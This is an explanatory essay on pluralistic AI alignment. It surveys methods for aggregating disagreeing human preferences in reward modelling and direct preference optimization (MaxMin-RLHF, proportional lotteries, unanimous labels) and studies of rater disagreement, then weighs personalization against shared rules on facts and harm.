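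In the example with caveats, a 12-seat jury that matched the public would have about seven members who prefer direct answers and five who prefer caveats. Replacing two of the seven with people who prefer caveats would reverse the verdict. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest such change, which shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors. It can't determine which jury is right, and a moderator could choose jurors to get the verdict they wanted. The jurors' votes are also predictions, so real people might vote differently, particularly after discussing the case.

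### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, designed a way to train a model for the group it serves worst. The developer chooses the number of groups but doesn't have to know who belongs to which:

1. Start with one reward model per group, and assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the votes of its own raters, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
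3. At each step of training the language model, find the group whose reward is lowest and adjust the model to raise it.

They tested the method on raters simulated by GPT-4. When two groups with different tastes were equal in size, an ordinary reward model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When one group was ten times larger, the model predicted the larger group's choices 72% of the time and the smaller group's 42%, which is worse than chance.

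On average across three pairs of groups, language models trained with MaxMin beat their starting model in 57% of comparisons by either group's standards. Models trained with a single reward model and the ten-to-one split won 55% by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. However, the MaxMin models seem to have learned from groups of equal size. Training with a single reward model on equal groups gave 55% and 53%, so MaxMin itself may have added only about four points for the second group. With 50 test prompts, a gain that small could be due to chance.

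A smaller experiment gave a more striking result. Of the simulated raters, 80% wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. The single reward model produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easier problem, because a review can be both positive and short, but an answer can't both include caveats and leave them out.

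Worst-off protection also ignores the size of each group. If only 1% of users wanted caveats, the rule would still give direct answers just a third of the time, which would lower the average benefit from 9.9 to 7.3.

A deeper problem, according to Shirali and colleagues, is that comparisons reveal only differences in benefit. If the majority's scores were 5 and 1 instead of 10 and 6, its members would vote the same way. But they would now look badly off, so the rule would raise the share of direct answers from 33% to 75%. Average benefit doesn't have this problem, because the change lowers the average for both styles by 3 points. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' scores avoid it. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore needs evidence of how well off each group is, which votes don't provide. Shirali and colleagues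 favor equal weights for everyone but accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

### Sharing answers out by chance

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, argue that a model's answers should reflect how many people hold each view. If 51% of people prefer answer A, a model that maximizes a learned reward always gives A. If support falls to 49%, it always gives B. A model that chose answers in proportion to their support would give A 51% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second.

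The simplest proportional rule is to pick a person at random and give that person's favorite answer. Social choice theorists call this a random dictatorship. A group can't raise its favorite's chances by lying about its other preferences, because those chances depend only on the group's size.

With three or more answers, though, pairwise votes don't show how many people rank each one first. Suppose half the public ranks A first, then B, then C, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair ties, and nobody ranks B first. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair still ties, but B is the favorite of half the public. Kim and colleagues' method computes which sets of first-choice shares could have produced the votes, then builds a policy that guarantees each favorite a chance related to its share. The method needs no group labels, but its guarantee is weaker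 than exact proportionality. Developers can also adjust it to favor an answer that beats all the others.

Proportional choice makes more sense for a set of answers than for a single one. If 60% of raters prefer poems that rhyme, a chatbot writing ten poems about a goldfish could make six rhyme and leave four in free verse. But someone who asks one question gets only one answer, and if it lacks the caveats they need, it doesn't help them that another user's answer included them.

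Maximal lotteries, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend for training language models, also use chance, but they use it to settle cases where majorities contradict each other. They don't help a minority that always loses. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other answer, or mixture of answers, can beat by majority margin on average. In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle of red, blue and green, each color gets a one-third chance. If one answer beats every other head to head, its probability is 100%, so the 60% who prefer direct answers would always get their way.

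### Learning the right policy from less data

Anonymous votes can't identify the policy with the highest average benefit, so Shirali and colleagues asked what would change if one person from every type of user judged every pair of answers.

They studied direct alignment, in which developers train a language model on comparisons without first building a reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For data in which every type votes on every pair, they found a consistent training penalty, meaning one that leads to the best policy given enough data. But it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

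Unanimous pairs are informative because of how the Bradley-Terry formula works. Each type's odds of preferring A to B are e raised to the difference in benefit for that type. If people vote independently, the odds multiply and the differences add up:

P(all prefer A) / P(all prefer B) = exp(sum of the types' differences in benefit)

The sum of the differences across types is the average difference times the number of types, so unanimous votes show which answer is better on average. For example, suppose two of three equally common types gain 1 unit from a direct answer over one with caveats, and the third loses 3. Caveats are better on average, but direct answers win 50.3% of all votes. Caveats win 73% of the pairs on which all three types agree, but those are only 9.4% of pairs, and the developer discards the rest.

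Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for direct methods. With more than three types of user, any consistent penalty of the standard form has to ignore every pair on which people disagree. Unanimity also becomes rarer as the number of types grows. If ten types each voted by coin toss, they would all agree on 0.2% of pairs.

The solution is to train a separate reward model for each type of rater, average the models' scores and use the averages to relabel the data. This uses every vote and still finds the best policy, provided each reward model is accurate. However, the developer has to know each rater's type and pay to train and store all the models.

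Shirali and colleagues ran a test with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length texts. They created unanimous labels by drawing new votes from the three types until all of them agreed. Ordinary reward training agreed with the true average benefit on 89.6% of pairs, and training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. For direct alignment, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Drawing new votes is easy in a simulation, but at the 9.4% rate in the example above, one unanimous label would take about 32 human votes.

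### What happened when researchers kept the disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several of these choices using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers to prompts about gender, scoring toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on five-point scales. About three people rated each answer, and their scores differed in 85% of cases.

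Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, a modest difference that would lower a 50% chance to 45%. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of rating an answer as more emotionally aware, and conservatives had about 27% higher odds than liberals.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small language models on ratings from one group at a time and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' responses. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. These results show that the choice of raters affects a model's behavior, but not that one group's ratings are better. GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness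 may be closer to that of some groups than others.

The method of combining ratings made a bigger difference than the choice of group:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per answer | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But the amount of data could explain much of the difference. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many training examples as keeping one label per answer, and the unanimous set contained only about 15% of the answers.

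Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average hides who disagreed just as a majority vote does. The benefit may therefore have come from information about degree, such as the difference between a mildly toxic answer and a very toxic one. Majority votes also work badly on a five-point scale, since three raters can easily give three different scores.

The results for rating scales support this explanation. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for a simple yes or no. Ali and colleagues made the coarser scales by merging the five-point ratings, and they dropped neutral ratings from the yes-or-no version, which also left it with less data. Nobody measured whether the people who had disagreed were happier with the resulting models. Lower toxicity is a reasonable goal, but a model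 could achieve it by following the strictest raters and ignoring the rest.

### For and against personalization

Gârbacea argues that a model trained for the average user may suit nobody. A student and a software engineer need different explanations of the same bug, and a compromise may be too technical for the student and too slow for the engineer. She reports that personalized models did 15–30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks.

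The computing power required is no longer a strong objection to personalization. Developers can put a user's preferences in the prompt or train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters for each user. One system that Gârbacea cites serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. Personalization also doesn't have to be perfect to help. In the example with caveats, a model that misjudged a user's taste 20% of the time would still average 8.9, compared with 7.6 for the best single style.

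The objections to detailed profiles are more serious. A system with data on which arguments and emotional appeals work on someone can use them to manipulate that person. It can infer health problems or political views from apparently harmless preferences. It may also keep showing people opinions they already hold, which makes it harder for them to change their minds. Some preferences are also too unstable to learn, as the contradictory ratings in PRISM suggest.

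Gârbacea replies that a uniform model manipulates people too, by making them more alike. She cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That harm is real, but pointing it out doesn't answer the objection, because a uniform model has no profile to help it choose the argument that will work on a particular person. Her stronger reply is that developers can limit what they personalize and let users see, correct and delete what the system has learned. A switch between direct answers and caveats would need no profile, and it would provide the whole gain in the example if people set it correctly.

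### Preserving variation for its own sake

Most arguments for keeping disagreement are based on its usefulness. Ali and colleagues, for example, point to lower toxicity. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that disagreement matters even if it improves no score. (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself.) In their view, differences between considered judgments express the variety of human values, and reducing them to one label creates a false consensus. They exclude mistakes such as misread instructions, but admit that mistakes are hard to tell from real differences and that preserving variation costs more.

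They want developers to choose raters as carefully as pollsters choose respondents, and to publish each rater's labels. The case for keeping better records is convincing, because a developer should have a good reason for deleting an answer that someone thought about and gave honestly. But respecting the people who hold a view doesn't require a model to act on it. Xu and colleagues recognize this when they compare AI systems to courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting judges' opinions with it.

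### Taste, fact and permissible harm

The right response depends on what the remaining disagreement is about. If people disagree over taste, such as whether a poem should rhyme, the choice mostly affects the reader, so the developer can let the reader decide rather than choose one preference for everyone.

A disagreement about facts is different, because more votes for a claim don't make it true. If 10% of raters still believe a false claim after a fact check, a proportional rule would have the model repeat it 10% of the time, and personalization would have the model repeat it to the people who already believe it. The model should instead give everyone the answer the evidence supports, and tell them when the evidence is unsettled.

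Disagreements about permissible harm involve people outside the conversation. The example with caveats counted only benefits to users, but a person someone wants to stalk has no say in how a chatbot answers the stalker. If each user could adjust the limit on harm, the users it is meant to stop could loosen it. A common rule also makes it easier to treat people fairly, since two tenants who describe the same eviction should learn about the same rights. And it makes public accountability possible, because an auditor can test one published rule but not millions of private variations.

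Gârbacea accepts most of this. She would let users choose style, tone and length, but keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. Her middle category, value-laden and sensitive topics, is harder. A user may reasonably want a religious perspective on grief, but a model that adapts every political answer to the user's party could leave people without shared facts to argue about.

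Somebody still has to choose the rule that raters share. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* distinguishes choosing values from deciding who has the authority to choose them, and by what process. Prescriptive annotation can make raters apply a rule consistently, but it can't give the rule's author that authority. A developer could consult a jury that includes the people most at risk, publish how each group judged the draft rule, and record objections to the final version. People whose objections were overruled would then know what the rule is and how to challenge it.

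One answer can involve all three kinds of disagreement. A parent who likes direct answers can get a child's acetaminophen dose in a single line, with no background or reassurance. The dose has to be correct whatever the parent believes. The line should include the daily limit even if the parent has turned caveats off, because the child bears the risk and didn't choose the setting.
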